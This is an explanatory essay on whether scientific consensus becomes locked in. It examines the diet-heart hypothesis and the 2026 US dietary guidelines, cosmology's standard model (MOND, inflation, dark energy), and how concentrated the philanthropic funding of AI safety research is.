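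Ramsden and colleagues pooled five trials, including Minnesota and Sydney, and estimated 13% more heart deaths on vegetable oil, with a margin of error from 17% fewer to 54% more. Each side has defensible reasons for the trials it excludes, but those exclusions also help its case. On balance, replacing a lot of saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat probably prevents some heart attacks, especially in people at high risk. There is much less support for replacing saturated fat with starch and sugar.

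### A critic writes the official evidence report

In January 2026, the US government published new guidelines based on a report by some of the hypothesis's leading critics. Ramsden compiled the report, *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, and Daisy Zamora, who had helped him recover the Minnesota data, was one of its nine review authors. The report concludes that trials do not support cutting saturated fat below 10% of calories or replacing it with oils rich in linoleic acid, and one section explains how the diet-heart hypothesis "persisted without causal evidence". It replaced a report by the government's own advisory committee, which had wanted to keep the existing advice.

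The critics' report has some of the same faults that critics found in the old consensus. Three of the nine authors disclosed money from the National Cattlemen's Beef Association, although Zamora had no interests to declare. In a letter published by CSPI (2026), doctors and researchers complained that most of the reviews were narrative, without a systematic method, and that one person had largely written most of them. They also objected to an uneven standard of proof. The report requires strong causal evidence before recommending highly processed foods over minimally processed ones, and it classes extracted vegetable oils as highly processed, so soybean oil needs more evidence in its favour than butter does.

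The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* still advise people to get no more than 10% of their calories from saturated fat, although Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced at their launch that the government was "ending the war on saturated fats" (Food Tank, *New dietary guidelines focus on reducing processed foods and promoting whole foods*, 2026). The guidelines also recommend full-fat dairy, list butter and beef tallow as cooking options, and call for more research on which fats are healthiest.

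These recommendations are hard to follow together. On a 2,000-calorie diet, 10% of calories is about 22 grams of saturated fat. The guidelines suggest three servings of dairy a day, and three cups of whole milk contain about 14 grams. A tablespoon of butter adds seven, which leaves almost nothing for meat, eggs or cheese. The American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026) said some of the new advice on fats was not evidence based. *Butter, Beef Tallow, and LDL* (Halpern, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the National Lipid Association still recommended plant oils for people at risk of heart disease.

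### How locked in was the hypothesis?

The rival hypothesis that sugar causes heart disease was serious enough to deserve testing, and researchers did some. The results were disappointing, and no later evidence against sugar is as strong as the genetic and drug evidence against LDL cholesterol. A better candidate for a neglected hypothesis is that the effect of cutting saturated fat depends on what people eat instead.

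The second check counts clearly against the field. In 1961, the American Heart Association gave its advice before anyone had run a randomised trial in the patients it was meant for. In 1977, the Senate committee extended similar advice to the whole country when the trials were few and conflicting. The link between LDL and heart disease later proved correct, but that doesn't mean people had good evidence at the time for the whole chain from dietary fat to heart disease.

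On the third check, supporters of the hypothesis passed over contrary trials, and the Minnesota team was very slow to publish. But funders did not deny money to the research that produced the unwelcome results. The government paid for the Minnesota trial, and one of the hypothesis's main supporters helped run it.

The result of the fourth check differs for each part of the hypothesis. The Women's Health Initiative reported in 2006 that a diet low in total fat had not reduced heart disease among nearly 49,000 women, and American guidelines have since dropped their limits on total fat and dietary cholesterol. They have kept the limit on saturated fat, but the evidence for it has also grown stronger, mainly through research on LDL. So the consensus on LDL is warranted, and the low-fat diet was oversold. There is a good case for replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat, but it is much less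 certain how much this helps a healthy person.

For decades, officials and food companies judged foods mainly by their fat, saturated fat and cholesterol content, and this habit was harder to change than the hypothesis itself. Margarine made from partially hydrogenated vegetable oil did well by that standard because it had less saturated fat than butter and no cholesterol. But it also contained trans fat, which raises LDL cholesterol and lowers high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol. Higher HDL cholesterol is usually a sign of lower heart disease risk. Feeding experiments had shown these effects by 1990, but according to *The Scientific Foundation*, American use of these margarines and shortenings kept rising until 2001.

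## Is cosmology's standard model locked in or well supported?

Cosmologists can't run trials, as nutrition scientists can, because they have only one universe to observe. They test a theory mainly by using it to predict measurements that nobody has made yet. Their standard model has done well enough on such tests to deserve most of its lead over rival theories. It is called ΛCDM, where the Greek letter lambda (Λ) stands for dark energy of constant strength and CDM for cold dark matter. Dark energy speeds up the expansion of the universe, while dark matter adds gravity without giving off light. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, puts the universe at 68.3% dark energy, 26.8% dark matter and 4.9% ordinary matter. Nobody knows what the first two, about 95% of the total, consist of.

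Critics say that cosmologists settled on these ingredients too easily and now neglect the alternatives. This criticism is weakest when applied to the model as a whole. It is strongest when applied to inflation, a theory about the universe's first fraction of a second that most cosmologists add to the model.

### How the steady-state theory lost

In 1948, Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle, who worked at Cambridge, proposed that the universe had no beginning. It was expanding, but new matter kept forming in the gaps between galaxies, so it always looked much the same. To keep the density constant, the amount of new matter has to be

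creation rate = 3 × expansion rate × density

where the 3 comes from the three dimensions of space. With the modern expansion rate and a density of five hydrogen atoms per cubic metre, this is about one new atom per cubic metre every billion years, far too little to detect.

The steady-state theory was a serious rival to the Big Bang. In 1948, the measured expansion rate implied that a universe with a beginning was less than two billion years old, but geologists already knew of older rocks. Someone who followed the evidence strictly could have rejected the Big Bang on those grounds. The conflict went away only as astronomers corrected their estimates of the distances to other galaxies, starting in the 1950s.

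The steady-state theory also predicted that distant regions, which we see as they were long ago, should look like nearby ones. At Cambridge, Martin Ryle tested this by counting radio sources. If sources are equally common everywhere, a survey that can detect sources four times fainter reaches twice as far and covers eight times the volume, so it should find eight times as many. The steady-state theory predicted slightly fewer. In 1955, Ryle's group reported a trend equivalent to about 64 times as many. Astronomers in Sydney found only about ten times as many, and the Cambridge survey was found to have often mistaken several faint sources for one bright one. By 1961, Ryle had better data, which showed about twelve times as many. Hoyle and his allies were right to distrust the first count, but the later one was a real problem for the theory.

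The decisive evidence came in 1965, when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Labs reported faint microwaves from every direction, with a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted in 1948 that a hot early universe would leave behind radiation at about five degrees. Hoyle suggested instead that small grains in space had absorbed starlight and re-emitted it as microwaves. But in 1990 the COBE satellite showed that the radiation matched a single temperature almost perfectly, whereas grains at many different distances should produce a blend of temperatures. Hoyle was still defending a modified steady-state theory in the 1990s.

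The consensus on the Big Bang was warranted. Most cosmologists accepted the theory only after the strong evidence arrived, and some prominent supporters of the steady-state theory, such as Dennis Sciama, changed their minds within a few years. Nobody had denied the steady-state side resources either, since Hoyle held a leading chair at Cambridge and published throughout.

### Galaxies that rotate too fast

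Planets far from the Sun move more slowly than planets close to it, because gravity weakens with distance. Stars and gas at the edge of a galaxy should do the same, but in the 1970s astronomers found that their speed stays roughly constant far beyond most of the visible matter. By Newton's law, if a galaxy contained only visible matter equal to 100 billion Suns, gas 160,000 light years from the centre should orbit at about 94 kilometres per second, and gas twice as far out at 66. In a real galaxy with that much visible matter, both speeds would be around 200. To explain the speed at the inner distance, the galaxy needs about three and a half times as much dark matter as visible matter.

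In 1983, the physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing the law of gravity instead. Cookson, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries*, give his rule, which people call modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND. Where Newtonian gravity g_N is far below a threshold a₀, the actual gravity is

g = √(g_N × a₀)

The threshold is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, about 80 billion times weaker than gravity on the Earth's surface. An orbit of radius r at speed v requires an acceleration of v²/r, and Newtonian gravity is GM/r², where M is the galaxy's visible mass and G is Newton's constant. Putting these into the rule gives

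v⁴ = G × M × a₀

The distance cancels out, so the speed is the same everywhere in a galaxy's outskirts. For a galaxy with the mass of 100 billion Suns, the speed is 200 kilometres per second, without any dark matter. A galaxy with 16 times the mass should rotate twice as fast.

Milgrom also predicted that faint, spread-out galaxies, where gravity is weak even near the centre, would rotate too fast for their visible matter almost everywhere. Stacy McGaugh and Erwin de Blok confirmed this in the 1990s. Cookson and colleagues, who reject the latest evidence for MOND, still call its predictive success with disc galaxies "unparalleled". Supporters of dark matter have reproduced similar patterns in simulations, but mostly after astronomers had found them.

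MOND does much worse on larger scales. In galaxy clusters, it still leaves about half of the required mass unexplained. The Bullet Cluster consists of two clusters that have collided. Most of its ordinary matter is hot gas left behind in the middle, but the gravity that bends light from more distant galaxies is centred on either side of the gas. Dark matter that passed straight through the collision would explain this easily.

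The microwave background is an even harder problem for MOND. Sound waves in the early universe left a pattern of warmer and cooler spots in it. When cosmologists plot the strength of this pattern against its scale, they see a series of peaks. In 1999, McGaugh correctly predicted the relative height of the second peak by assuming there was no dark matter, but the same assumption makes the third peak much too low. Constantinos Skordis and Tom Złośnik published a version of MOND in 2021 that fits the peaks, though it does so by adding fields that behave like dark matter in the early universe.

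Cookson and colleagues also cite a comparison of galaxy rotation with radio tracking of the Cassini spacecraft at Saturn, which contradicts the usual versions of MOND at 8.7σ. The σ is a unit of uncertainty. Chance alone produces a mismatch of 2σ or more about once in 20 tries, 3σ or more once in 370, and 5σ or more less than once in a million.

Dark matter's own weakness is that nobody has detected a particle of it. The LUX-ZEPLIN team reported in 2024 that its detector, which holds seven tonnes of liquid xenon in a former gold mine in South Dakota, had found nothing. Since 2007, such experiments have lowered by a factor of more than 10,000 the limit on how strongly the most popular candidate particle can interact with ordinary atoms. These results are good evidence against many versions of that candidate. But they are weak evidence against dark matter in general, and no number of them could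 refute it, because detectors of this kind would miss particles that interact only through gravity.

### Pairs of stars as a test

Both theories can be made to fit a rotating galaxy, so wide binaries are a better test. These are pairs of stars that orbit each other at thousands of times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Their pull on each other is weak enough for Milgrom's rule to apply, but their orbits are too small to contain enough dark matter to affect their motion. MOND predicts that they orbit about 20% faster than they would under Newton's law, as if gravity were about 1.4 times as strong. The Gaia satellite has measured the motion of thousands of these pairs, and researchers disagree about what the data show.

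Cookson and colleagues selected pairs of stars within about 420 light years of Earth and found no increase in speed. For their cleanest sample, they calculated that Newtonian gravity was up to 1,500 times more likely than MOND. One of them, Indranil Banik, had argued for MOND in a long review four years earlier.

Chae and Yoon (2026), in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, replied that one of the quality checks biases the result. It removes pairs if the uncertainty in their speed, divided by the speed of a circular Newtonian orbit, is above a fixed limit. Faster pairs tend to have larger uncertainties, so the check removes more of them. When Chae and Yoon applied it to simulated pairs that obeyed Newton's law, the widest ones seemed to move too slowly. The objection is fair, but the size of the bias depends on the precision of the data.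 It was substantial with errors of 35 metres per second and almost disappeared with errors of 20. In a sample with eight times as many pairs in the weak-gravity range, Chae and Yoon found a MOND-like effect at more than 3σ.

A second exchange shows even more clearly how much the result depends on the analysis. In *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration* (2026), Chae's group used 36 pairs with precise speeds in all three dimensions and found gravity about 1.6 times as strong as Newton's law predicts. Saad and Ting (2026), in *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits*, analysed the same 36 pairs and got 1.00, which matches Newton's law. Astronomers can accurately measure the distance between two stars across the sky, but not along the line of sight. Saad and Ting treated the size of each orbit as an unknown to estimate from all the data. When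 they calculated the true separation directly from the separation on the sky, as Chae's group had done, their answer rose to 1.56.

Saad and Ting's approach seems more natural, but their result doesn't rule out MOND. Its 95% range, 0.66 to 1.54, includes MOND's predicted value of about 1.4. In *High-Precision Differential Radial Velocities of C3PO Wide Binaries* (2026), they also tested 57 pairs from another survey. Those pairs conflicted with MOND at 2.5σ or 1.5σ, depending on the formula used for the change from strong to weak gravity, which MOND doesn't specify.

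According to CNRS's *Gaia DR4* (2026), a press release from the French national research agency, a new Gaia catalogue based on 66 months of observations came out on 2 December 2026. The extra data may help, but they won't settle a disagreement about modelling unless the two sides also agree on their methods before they see the results.

### Jobs and telescope time

The astronomer Martín López-Corredoira argues that cosmologists don't work on alternatives to the standard model because the alternatives are less developed, which keeps them that way. He compares the standard model's support to a growing snowball, much as in Arthur's model of competing technologies. McGaugh has written about hostile reviewers and the risk that MOND poses to a young astronomer's career. The astrophysicist David Merritt objects mainly to cosmologists' method. He argued in 2017 that they had added dark matter and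 dark energy to save a theory that observations had already contradicted.

The best-known case involving telescope time is Halton Arp's. He thought that some quasars were much closer than other astronomers inferred from their light, and that nearby galaxies had ejected them. In the early 1980s, the committee that allocated telescope time at the California observatories where he worked stopped giving him time for this work, and he moved to Germany. Much larger surveys later failed to find the patterns he expected. The committee was probably right about the hypothesis, but it made its decision before this evidence existed.

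Defenders of the standard model reply that adding an unseen ingredient is legitimate if it then predicts something new. Astronomers inferred Neptune from the motion of Uranus and found it where they expected. They also inferred a planet called Vulcan from the motion of Mercury, but it did not exist, and the law of gravity was wrong. Dark matter looks more like Neptune, since cosmologists first proposed it to explain galaxies and clusters, and it later accounted for the peaks in the microwave background. As for careers, McGaugh is a professor with a long publication record, and anyone can download Gaia's data for free, but we can learn little from this about people who left the field or chose a safer topic. These critics also rely mostly on personal experience, as critics of the amyloid hypothesis did, and unfair treatment is hard to prove that way.

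MOND passes the first of the four checks because it was a serious rival with successful predictions. On the second, dark matter was already the leading explanation in the 1980s, well before the microwave background provided the strongest evidence for it. The third check can't be settled without data on who gets money and jobs. On the fourth, failed searches have led physicists to look for other kinds of dark matter rather than another law of gravity, which is reasonable given MOND's failures on large scales. Most cosmologists are therefore justified in believing in dark matter, but it is less clear that enough of them work on why MOND's simple rule predicts the rotation of galaxies so well.

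### Is inflation too flexible to test?

Inflation is the idea that the universe grew enormously in a tiny fraction of a second at its beginning. The physicist Alan Guth proposed it in 1981, partly to explain why space is so close to flat. In flat space, the angles of even a vast triangle add up to 180 degrees. Without inflation, any curvature becomes more important as the universe expands, so the early universe would have had to be extraordinarily close to flat. During inflation, the relative importance of curvature instead falls with the square of the universe's size. If the universe grows by a factor of 10²⁶, curvature becomes 10⁵² times less important.

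Inflation also explains where galaxies came from. It would have stretched tiny quantum fluctuations into regions of slightly higher and lower density. Most versions of inflation predict that these density variations are nearly equally strong at every scale, but slightly weaker at small ones. Cosmologists measure this with a number n, which is exactly 1 if the strength is the same at every scale. The Planck satellite measured 0.965, with an uncertainty of 0.004, so the small departure from 1 is clear.

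In early 2017, Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb attacked inflation in *Scientific American*. Steinhardt had helped develop the theory in the 1980s. The three argued that data from the Planck satellite had ruled out its simplest versions and that it needed unlikely starting conditions. They also objected that inflation, once it begins, usually continues forever somewhere. They said it then produces endless regions with every possible set of properties, so no observation could count against it.

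Two versions of inflation show what is right and wrong about this argument. Both depend on N, which measures how much the universe grew after the fluctuations we see today formed, and is usually around 60. Both also predict r, the strength of gravitational waves from inflation relative to the density fluctuations.

| Version | Formula for n | Formula for r | With N = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple quadratic model | 1 − 2/N | 8/N | n = 0.967, r = 0.13 |
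| Starobinsky's model (1980) | 1 − 2/N | 12/N² | n = 0.967, r = 0.003 |

By 2021, telescopes at the South Pole had shown that r is below about 0.036. That rules out the quadratic model but is consistent with Starobinsky's. Observations can therefore rule out individual versions of inflation, but theorists have proposed dozens, and others could replace Starobinsky's if it failed too.

Guth, Stephen Hawking and 31 other physicists made the first half of this point in a published reply. They wrote that inflation is a class of models, that experiments test these models one at a time, and that a theory is still scientific even if some of its predictions depend on the version. They also mentioned that more than 9,000 scientists had written over 14,000 papers on inflation. This shows that inflation is popular and fruitful, but a field in an information cascade would also have many researchers and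 papers. Their argument about testing is better, although they don't say what result would make them give up the whole class.

Ijjas and Steinhardt prefer a universe that shrank slowly and then bounced. Like inflation, slow contraction can smooth and flatten space, but it should produce no detectable gravitational waves. Finding such waves would be strong evidence for inflation and against this kind of bounce. Not finding them would be much less informative, because many versions of inflation predict waves too weak to detect. In 2014, the BICEP2 team announced that it had found gravitational waves from inflation, with r at about 0.2. Less than a year later, a joint analysis with the Planck team showed that dust in our own galaxy could account for the signal. Researchers were thus willing to withdraw a result that would have favoured the dominant theory.

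Inflation does worst on the second check. It became popular in the 1980s because it solved puzzles, before anyone had measured the fluctuations it predicts. Its simplest versions also required a flat universe, yet many surveys found less than a third of the matter needed for one. Astronomers didn't discover the dark energy that makes up the difference until 1998. The rival theory was also weak, because nobody had a settled account of how a bounce would work. Steinhardt and Loeb were professors at Princeton and Harvard, so we can learn little from their case about whether a junior critic could get funding. The fourth check is hard to apply, because no decisive evidence against inflation has appeared and it is unclear what such evidence would look like. If anything in cosmology is locked in, it is probably the general idea of inflation, within which many models still compete.

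### Do cosmologists copy one another's numbers?

Supporters of ΛCDM often point out that very different methods give the same figures. This is strong evidence only if researchers arrive at those figures independently. They might instead stop looking for errors once they get the expected answer, which would make results cluster too closely around the accepted value.

Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, compared 637 measurements published between 1990 and 2010 with the best values available in 2011, which came largely from the WMAP satellite. Before 2000, the true errors were about twice as large as researchers had stated. For the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding, one camp had found values near 50 and another had found values near 100, and their error margins mostly did not overlap. The accepted value turned out to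 be about 70. After 2000, the stated errors were about right on average.

Dark energy was the exception. If error margins are accurate, about a third of measurements should miss the true value by more than 1σ. Croft and Dailey found 28 measurements of the amount of dark energy since 2003, so about nine should have missed by that much, but only two did. If the measurements were independent, the chance of two or fewer misses would be about 0.2%.

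But the measurements were not independent. They came from only about 11 groups, some of which used the same data or assumed WMAP's results from the start. If we treat them as roughly equivalent to 11 independent measurements with one miss, the chance of so few misses rises to about 9%. Researchers may also have been too cautious and overstated their errors. Croft and Dailey accept all of these explanations as possible. The measurements clustered around 72.6%, compared with the 68.3% that Schilling gives today. Most of the 28 were too imprecise to distinguish between these figures, so their agreement made the older one look more secure than it was.

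Distances to nearby galaxies show a similar pattern. In 2008, the astronomer Bradley Schaefer reported that 31 recent distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of the Milky Way, agreed with the standard value much better than their stated errors allowed. In *Clustering of Local Group distances* (2014), De Grijs, Wicker and Bono followed this up with 233 distances published since 1990 and concluded that strong publication bias was unlikely to be the main cause. Many of the papers had used overlapping samples of stars and similar methods, so their results were bound to agree. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks, even if researchers weren't steering their results towards the accepted value.

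One remedy is blind analysis, which *Cosmological Parameters from Observations of Galaxy Clusters* (2011) recommends. A computer adds a secret number to the result, and the researchers remove it only after they have fixed their methods, so they can't steer the analysis toward a particular answer. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) report in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* that the Dark Energy Survey, which mapped galaxies from a telescope in Chile, kept its final cosmological results hidden until the team had settled its choices and finished its tests.

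### Is dark energy getting weaker?

Cosmologists have already changed their standard model once in response to a surprise. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes how the physicist Joshua Frieman began planning a workshop in 1997 on "missing energy", then a niche idea, and only a few dozen people signed up. Early in 1998, two teams reported that the expansion of the universe was speeding up, based on observations of exploding stars, or supernovae. Far more people then wanted to come, and dark energy soon became part of the standard model.

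The next surprise may be that dark energy isn't constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps the positions of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and cosmologists use this distance as a ruler. Its apparent size at different times in the past reveals how fast the universe was expanding. To look for change in dark energy, they usually fit the formula

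w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Dark energy of constant strength has w = −1 at all times. If w is above −1, dark energy thins out as space expands, and if w is below −1, it becomes denser. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, combined DESI's data with the microwave background and 2,884 likely supernovae, and got w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60. On those figures, dark energy was at its densest when the universe was about 77% of its present size, and it has been weakening ever since.

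Camilleri and colleagues also trace how the strength of the evidence has changed. Each column in the table uses a different collection of supernovae.

| DESI data used | Pantheon+ | Union3 | Dark Energy Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2.5σ | 3.5σ | 3.9σ |
| Second release | 2.8σ | 3.8σ | 4.2σ |
| Second release, with revised supernova data | 3.2σ | 3.4σ | 3.2σ |

The combined sample gives 3.3σ. The odds that chance produced the largest figure have therefore risen from roughly one in 37,000 to about one in 1,000. The revisions lowered two of the figures but raised the third, which is some reassurance that researchers weren't simply steering back toward the standard model. The three columns now agree closely, but they share many supernovae and some corrections, so they aren't three separate confirmations. Camilleri and colleagues also found only weak support for changing dark energy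 in a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for its extra adjustable numbers.

No single dataset is enough to show that dark energy changes over time. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found no significant preference for changing dark energy in DESI's data alone, but a 2.8σ preference after adding data from the cosmic microwave background. Abbott and colleagues found a 2.2σ preference in the Dark Energy Survey's own data and 3.0σ in all the data combined. Without the supernovae, whose brightness is the hardest part to calibrate, the preference was still 2.6σ. The signal is therefore unlikely to come from one faulty survey, but small errors in several surveys could produce it.

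Experts disagree publicly about DESI's result. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she was very convinced by it and would be excited to see ΛCDM ruled out. George Efstathiou of the University of Cambridge is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. His caution is reasonable, given how quickly the BICEP2 result was overturned. The field also does not seem closed to evidence against its standard model, since DESI's consortium has almost 1,000 researchers and cosmologists have followed up its results within months.

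This openness has limits. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) points out that the data can show that the universe expanded differently from what ΛCDM predicts, but not whether the cause is a new form of dark energy or a different law of gravity. Most of the discussion assumes dark energy, so cosmologists could replace ΛCDM without questioning that assumption. According to *An Interplay Between Fractional Calculus and Holographic Dark Energy* (2026), DESI has now mapped nearly 47 million galaxies and quasars, and its next public release should come in 2028. If the signal then passes 5σ in several independent combinations of data and most cosmologists still defend a constant Λ, the charge of lock-in will be much harder to dismiss.

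## Who pays for AI safety research, and what gets studied?

AI safety researchers rely much more on private money than cosmologists who disagree about dark energy, who can test their theories on data that large public projects release for free. Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of the philanthropic money on a detailed recent list in 2025. Companies and governments also pay for research, but nobody has published the full amount. Papers at major conferences match Coefficient Giving's stated worries only loosely.

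### The main funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for 13 philanthropic funders, including Manifund itself. The figures below are in millions of dollars, as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Gave in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Its stake in OpenAI |
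| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Not given |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
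| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient Giving and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not given | 10 | Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Various donors |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Various donors |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, works mainly with Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Facebook co-founder Moskovitz started in 2011. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of total funding in 2025 (409 of 566) and should provide 54% in 2026 (1,000 of 1,852).

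Another way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result. Ten equal funders would score 10. This list scores 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026, about what two and then three equal funders would score. Coefficient Giving expects to more than double its own giving, but the others together expect to give over five times as much as they did in 2025.

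These percentages are rough. The $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, but leaves out grants missing from the public database. Coefficient Giving said it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and bringing people into the field, which would make its share 69%. The figures for 2026 are even less certain. The $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, and if a quarter of it went to risks other than AI, the share would be 47%. But the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess, and without it the share would be 62%.

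The list also counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, which now makes grants of its own, and AISTOF gives some of its money through Manifund. These sums are too small to change the percentages much. The more important overlap is that the same donors finance several of the funds. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he tentatively offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding both to Coefficient Giving's total raises its share only to 56%, but nearly half of SFF's main round depends on the field's largest donor. SFF still has its own recommenders, who might judge a proposal differently.

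The overlap between funders is easier to see from a grantee's side. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that FAR.AI, a research organisation, had won commitments from five main supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology has itself received money from Coefficient Giving. The AI Safety Fund is an industry fund whose donors also include Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The five supporters are therefore less independent than the list suggests, though FAR.AI is still safer with five than with one.

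Researchers with an unusual idea can apply to fewer funders than the table implies. Only six of the 13 accept general applications, and those six account for about 8% of the money expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, and most of its open calls are for topics it has chosen. Through *Project Tailwind*, which began in September 2026, it asks founders to start organisations working on problems "that no one owns" and lists initiatives it would like to fund. Founding new organisations may steer a young field more easily than paying established scientists to change topic, which Myers studied.

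### Company and government money

The table's largest omission is AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, whose budgets are not public. Coefficient Giving's share of all funding in 2025 would fall below half if companies, governments and unlisted donors together spent more than about $250 million. At $1 million per researcher, including computing, that would pay for 250 people. The leading companies could plausibly employ that many, so Coefficient Giving may dominate philanthropic funding for the field but not its total funding.

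Company gifts to outside researchers are smaller and better documented. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support, has had just over $10 million since late 2023. In September 2026, the data company Mercor committed $5 million. In October, NVIDIA committed computing that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

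The UK government's AI Security Institute has over £27 million (roughly $35 million) for its Alignment Project. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF have contributed, but nobody has published how much each gave, so it is unclear how much of the total is public money. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities one-year awards of about $1.5 million for work on interpretability, control and related subjects.

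These outside programmes come to about $100 million, counting one year of NVIDIA's computing and everything else in full except the American awards. Including them would reduce Coefficient Giving's expected share for 2026 from 54% to 51%. That share therefore depends mostly on the companies' internal spending. This spending pays for research the companies choose, usually on their own models, so it is a poor substitute for independent funding if the aim is for different people to choose what to study.

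### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures are "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and hopes that others will correct the two organizations' blind spots. As an example, it says it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of that work.

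It also estimates that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. If that is right, the field is missing out on good work. If donors could freely move money to the best remaining project, the last dollar from each would do about the same amount of good. But the estimate comes from an appeal for donors that doesn't show the calculation.

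Some of these gaps are deliberate. In January 2025, Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, reported that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. These included:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- research on digital sentience, or whether AI systems could have experiences
- groups associated with the rationalist community, such as the web forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations
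- many think tanks outside the United States that were wary of seeming to be under an American funder's influence

Todd also said that many organisations got about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures, so losing its support could threaten their survival. Coefficient Giving still describes some conservative groups as a possibly poor fit for Good Ventures, even where their AI policy work might be influential and helpful. A funder can have good reasons for such a decision, but those reasons may have little to do with whether the research is promising.

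Other funders have filled some of the gaps. Macroscopic supports research on AI welfare, and Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI development. The team behind LessWrong created Lightcone Commons, whose 15 evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Moskovitz is one of its funders, so his money could again reach projects from the rationalist community, this time on other people's advice. Lightcone Commons had not published its first round of grants by 1 November, so it is too early to say how much of his money will reach them.

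### New money from AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation could soon be the second-largest funder. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its website lists "AI resilience" as one of its three priority programmes, alongside medical research and support for civil society. The resilience programme covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026, the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. By November, Manifund had found no published list of the grants and no way for AI safety researchers to apply, so outsiders can't yet tell how much of the money will fund safety research or who will do it.

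Anthropic's founders and employees may have far more to give. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund.

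It is too early to budget for these sums. Sataua (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic calls the founders' pledge voluntary and revocable in its own filing. That headline is from October, so the pledge's estimated value rose by about 40% in a month, and it could fall just as fast. Anthropic will add up to three dollars for each dollar an employee gives, but Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of all these donations depends on the share price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and some of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare.

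Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, more than the 13 funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026 combined. Coefficient Giving's share would then fall to about 26%.

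New donors won't necessarily be independent. People who made their money at one AI company may share its views about which safety research is useful, and would also have a financial interest in its success. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI as well. A crash in AI shares could therefore hit several funders at once, including some that look unrelated in the table.

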